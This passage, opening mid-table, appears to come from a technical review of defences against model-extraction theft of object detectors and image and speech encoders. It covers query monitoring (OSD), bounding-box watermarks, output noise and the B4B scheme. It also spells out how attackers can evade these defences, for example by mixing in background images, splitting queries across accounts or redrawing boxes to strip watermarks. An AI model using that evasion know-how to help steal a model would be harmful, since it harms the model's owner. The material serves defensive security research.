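| Same | HuBERT Base | 10 hours | Keyword accuracy | 96.30 → 95.07 | 99% | Gap closed 68% |
| Same | HuBERT Base | 10 hours | Intent accuracy | 98.34 → 90.43 | 92% | Gap closed 61% |
| Same | HuBERT Base | 10 hours | Emotion accuracy | 64.92 → 62.11 | 96% | Gap closed 61% |
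| Same | HuBERT Base | 10 hours | Diarization error | 5.88 → 7.16 | Error 1.2 times as high | Gap closed 35% |

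## Whether defences built for classifiers carry over

A model's owner can watch for users whose queries look like theft, alter the answers so that they make poor training data, or plant a mark that later identifies a copy. Classifier defences of all three types usually depend on features that detectors and encoders lack, such as a probability for every category.

### Watching the queries to a detector

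Some attacks on classifiers send artificial pictures or pictures unrelated to the task, so a defender can look for queries unlike the training data. This defence doesn't work for detectors. They return nothing for most unrelated pictures, so someone stealing a driving detector sends street scenes, as its customers do.

In their 2024 paper, which reused CloudLeak and MEAOD as test attacks, Li and colleagues tried two classifier defences on detectors. One flags queries unlike the training data, and the other, HODA, judges users by how difficult their queries are for the model. The defences classified only 39% to 68% of simulated users correctly and flagged 40% to 75% of the honest ones. In each test, 20 of the 28 simulated users were honest, so labelling every user honest would have been correct 71% of the time. Li and colleagues say little about how they adapted the two defences, and a better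 adaptation might improve the results.

Their own system, OSD, looks at how varied a user's pictures are. It rests on the idea that a thief needs examples of everything the detector can do, while a customer usually has one job for it. The owner first trains a small network on top of the victim's own features, so that similar objects get similar vectors and the vectors spread out evenly. The owner then goes through the training set and keeps about 20,000 vectors that are not too similar to one another, called anchors. Whenever a user sends a picture, OSD computes a vector for each object in it and marks the nearby anchors as covered. After n queries, the user's score is

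v = (anchors covered / all anchors) / n

Suppose a car park sends 500 pictures that cover 400 of 20,000 anchors. Its coverage is 0.02 and its v is 0.00004. An attacker whose 500 pictures cover 3,000 anchors has a coverage of 0.15 and a v of 0.0003. OSD treats a user as a suspect when their v exceeds a threshold.

It then tests each suspect by randomly moving the corners of the large boxes it returns. Li and colleagues expect an attacker's substitute to become worse at large objects, so that it chooses fewer pictures of them. OSD compares the share of large objects before and after:

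P = (share of large objects in later queries) / (share in earlier queries)

If the share falls from 30% to 18%, P is 0.6. OSD blocks a user whose P is below a threshold and clears the others.

Li and colleagues tested OSD on everyday pictures, driving scenes and aerial photographs, with four victim models in each setting. Its accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, and it flagged 0% to 10% of honest users. Overall, it caught 82 of 96 attackers and flagged 10 of 240 honest users. When OSD detected the attackers, their copies had reached only 7% to 14% of the victim's mAP50. OSD made each query take about 10% to 23% longer.

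The second check reduces false alarms but also makes OSD miss more attackers. With the coverage check alone, OSD caught 93 of the 96 attackers and flagged 34 honest users, assuming the same sample sizes. Even the lower false-alarm rate of 10 in 240 would be a problem for a large service, since one with 10,000 honest customers would block about 400 of them.

The check with moved boxes works only on attackers who choose their queries according to what the substitute has learned, as CloudLeak and MEAOD do. An attacker who picks all the pictures in advance, at random or with an image generator, would send the same mixture whatever the detector returned, and OSD would probably not flag them. Even with adaptive attackers, it isn't obvious which way the mixture would shift, because a substitute that has learned large objects badly might be more uncertain about them, which would lead the attacker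 to send more pictures of them.

Attackers who know about OSD can also mix empty backgrounds into their queries or send only common objects. When Li and colleagues tried this on everyday pictures and driving scenes, OSD missed 23 of 64 attackers, up from 8. It missed 7 of 8 for the Fast R-CNN victim on everyday pictures. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker with several accounts might get past OSD, for instance by sending only cars from one account and only animals from another.

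### A watermark in the boxes

Koda and Morikawa assume that the theft will succeed and try to make the copy recognisable. In their method, bounding-box watermarking, the service slightly enlarges only the boxes around one narrow group of objects. A substitute trained on these answers learns to draw oversized boxes around those objects. If the attacker later sells access to the substitute, the owner can send it pictures and check whether its boxes are oversized.

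To choose the group, the owner crops every object out of the training set, turns each crop into a vector with a separate image network, and searches for the tightest cluster that holds a chosen share of the objects. On VOC, a 2% cluster consisted mostly of compact cars. A tight cluster is easier for the substitute to learn, and an attacker is less likely to have clean examples from it.

The owner then compares the suspect's box with the victim's box for each object that both detect:

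d = (suspect's width / victim's width) × (suspect's height / victim's height)

The suspiciousness score is the average d for the chosen group divided by the average d for all other objects. If a suspect model's boxes are 10% larger in area around compact cars and the right size around other objects, the score is 1.10. An independently trained model should score about 1.

For each setting, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 watermarked copies and 30 honest models and reported the AUROC, the percentage chance that a random copy scores higher than a random honest model. An AUROC of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect separation. The table gives results for boxes enlarged by 5%, 10% and 20% in width and height. The CityPersons rows, for street pictures of pedestrians, come from an earlier version of the paper; the published version uses COCO instead.

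| Dataset | Target share of objects altered | 5% larger | 10% larger | 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 1% | 43.4 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| VOC 2007 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 2% | 71.8 | 94.6 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 3% | 90.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| COCO subset | 2% | 94.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CityPersons | 3% | 72.7 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| CityPersons | 5% | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

The watermark needs a group that a detector can recognise. The 1% cluster on VOC consisted of blurry crops with little in common, and the CityPersons cluster consisted of dim figures in the dark.

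Koda and Morikawa describe the best results as 100% accuracy, but an owner who accuses a competitor needs to know how often the test would flag an honest model. The test raised no false alarms on 30 honest models, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Those models also differed only in their random seeds, whereas a real competitor would have used other pictures and other annotators, who might happen to draw loose boxes around compact cars. Something similar happened on CityPersons, where copies without any watermark drew larger boxes around the chosen group and reached an AUROC of 87.1.

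### What the watermark costs and how well it survives

An attacker wouldn't notice the watermark from the copy's test score. With 3% of objects altered and boxes 20% larger, the mAP50 of marked copies differed from that of unmarked copies by at most 0.1 points out of 100 on VOC, traffic signs and COCO.

Koda and Morikawa don't report how much mAP honest customers lose, but the effect on a single box can be calculated. A perfect box enlarged by 5% in both width and height has an IoU of 1/1.05², or 0.91, with the original, and still counts as correct at nine of the ten thresholds in mAP50:95. Enlarged by 20%, it has an IoU of 0.69 and counts as correct at only four. Since the service alters 2% or 3% of boxes, the average loss should be small, but a customer who counts or measures compact cars would get altered boxes almost every time.

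Koda and Morikawa tried to remove the watermark, as an attacker might, by pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and by fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures amounting to 10% of the attacker's data. Neither removed it without also ruining the copy as a detector. The fine-tuning test on traffic signs was easy for the defender, because the clean pictures contained no objects from the chosen group. The watermark also carried over to copies with different architectures, where the AUROC was 100 in five of six tests and 92.9 in the sixth.

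An attacker who can find the altered boxes does much better. Koda and Morikawa simulated one who corrects 80% of them. With 3% of objects altered and boxes 5% larger, the AUROC fell from 100 to 72.1 on VOC and from 90.9 to 41.1 on traffic signs, but only to 99.6 on COCO. They consider such an attacker unrealistic, because a detector's ordinary boxes are also slightly wrong, which makes the altered ones hard to spot. But the attacker might not need to find them. A general-purpose model such as SAM 3 could redraw every box, using the victim's box only as a hint, though no one seems to have tested this.

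### The dispute over MEAOD's copies

In the MEAOD paper, Li and colleagues claim that watermarks and fingerprints don't work against their attack. They argue that the substitute learns too little about the victim, such as where its decision boundaries lie, because it trains on real pictures with its ordinary loss, but they ran no experiment to support this. They suggest instead that a service could randomly report low confidence for some good detections, so that the attacker filters them out, but admit that this could affect ordinary users.

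Koda and Morikawa trained their copies the way Li and colleagues describe, on real pictures with the victim's boxes as labels and the usual loss, and the watermark transferred. Their experiments are better evidence than an untested argument. The argument fails for this type of watermark because the mark is in the labels themselves, so a substitute can learn it without learning anything about decision boundaries. MEAOD's label repair would probably leave the mark in place too, since it discards doubtful boxes and adds missing ones but doesn't resize the rest.

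Li and colleagues could still be right about other marks. Some owners train the victim model to give a hidden response only when a picture contains a special pattern, and an attacker who never sends that pattern may never copy the response. Fingerprints that compare decision boundaries could fail for the reason Li and colleagues give.

Nobody has tested bounding-box watermarking on a copy made with MEAOD, which uses query pictures from a different dataset than the victim's training data. The closest test used a victim trained on VOC and query pictures from COCO. The AUROC for detecting the watermark was 4 out of 100 when the owner aimed to alter 1% of boxes, and 100 when the target was 3% or 5%. The share of boxes altered was almost the same at the 1% and 3% targets (0.60% and 0.63%), so success depends heavily on which objects the owner picks. If the attacker's pictures contain none of those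 objects, the copy carries no watermark.

### Noise and truncation on an encoder's vectors

The owner of a classifier can distort the probabilities it returns without changing the top category, so a customer who wants only the category loses nothing. An encoder's customer, like an attacker, trains a model on the whole vector, so anything that makes the vectors less useful to attackers tends to make them less useful to customers too.

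Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of a CIFAR-10 encoder and measured how it affected a customer who trained a small classifier on them. Noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 lowered the customer's accuracy from 66.7% to 63.1% and that of a classifier built on a stolen copy of the encoder from 66.3% to 63.4%. Noise with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 was a better defence, lowering the customer's accuracy from 67.1% to 65.7% and the copy's from 66.3% to 56.9%. But this noise mostly shifts every vector by the same amount, and an attacker could remove the shift by subtracting the average vector.

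Truncation, which keeps the largest numbers in a vector and sets the others to zero, has the same drawback. *Can't Steal?* (2022) reports that both noise and truncation weaken theft but may badly degrade the encoder, and *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) reports that noise harms the encoder more than it hinders theft. Both papers propose attacks, which could bias them against defences, but their results agree with those of Dziedzic and colleagues. *BESA* reports that attackers can partly undo such changes, with copies regaining up to 24.63% in accuracy.

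A more careful classifier defence, prediction poisoning, computes the change to the model's outputs that most misleads the attacker's training while barely affecting the customer's. For an encoder, the owner would have to simulate both the attacker's and the customer's models and guess which labels each customer is training on. Dziedzic and colleagues consider that this would take too much computation and depend too heavily on assumptions.

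Other classifier defences also worked less well for encoders. Almost any picture is a reasonable query to an encoder, so suspicious queries are hard to define. Dziedzic and colleagues could sometimes recognise two altered versions of the same picture, but this doesn't catch the simplest attack, which sends each picture once. They also tried dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect model behaves differently on the victim's private training data. It gave a clear signal for some supervised ImageNet classifiers but none for the encoders, probably because encoders overfit less.

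### Coverage and watermarks for encoders

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, add noise according to how much of the encoder's vector space a user has explored, an idea similar to OSD's coverage. They divide the space into 4,096 buckets and track the share E that each user's vectors have reached. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ · ( exp( ln(α/λ) · E/β ) − 1 )

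with λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. A user who has reached 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002. At 60% it is 0.03, and at 80% it is 1. Noise of around 0.5 is enough to reduce their test classifiers to guessing.

Customers working on a single task reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while queries using varied ImageNet pictures reached about 80% after 100,000. The defence lowered the customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 90.41% to 90.24%. It lowered the score of a copy made with 100,000 queries from 68.1% to 12.0%, and that of a copy made with 50,000 from 65.2% to 35.7%. An attacker does better by stopping early, though the copy is still poor.

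B4B also scrambles each account's vectors differently, so that an attacker can't simply pool answers from several accounts. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy that scored 39.6%, and six accounts sharing 100,000 queries produced one that scored 26.6%. B4B protected much better than fixed noise did. But the honest customers in the tests each had a single narrow classification task, and a company indexing a large, varied picture library would look like an attacker.

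Encoders can carry watermarks too. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an encoder to detect whether a picture had been rotated by more or less than 180 degrees. Stolen copies were usually right 54% to 64% of the time, against 50% for an unrelated encoder. The difference was small but statistically clear, and the owner had to train the encoder with the mark from the start. *SSLGuard* (2022) plants a mark based on a secret vector and simulates a theft during training to make the mark survive. In its tests on seven image datasets, the mark survived theft, pruning and fine-tuning. Marks designed without such a simulation can vanish. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* tested one that appeared 99.87% of the time in the protected encoder but only 17.04% of the time in the stolen copy.

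### Speech encoders

No one seems to have tested any of these defences on a speech encoder. Hsu and colleagues included none in their attack on HuBERT and WavLM, and the encoder defences described here all protect image encoders.

A defence that adds more noise as a customer's queries cover more of the representation space would be difficult to transfer to speech encoders. Almost any long recording contains most of the sounds of its language, so an honest customer's frames would quickly spread over much of the space. The owner could average the vectors over each clip before measuring coverage, but the attack needs few clips. Ten hours of audio is about 2,300 clips of the maximum length, so an attacker might finish before the noise grew large enough to matter. A watermark looks more promising, because the attack trains the substitute to match the victim's vectors directly, and Dziedzic and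 colleagues' rotation mark passed to copies trained that way.
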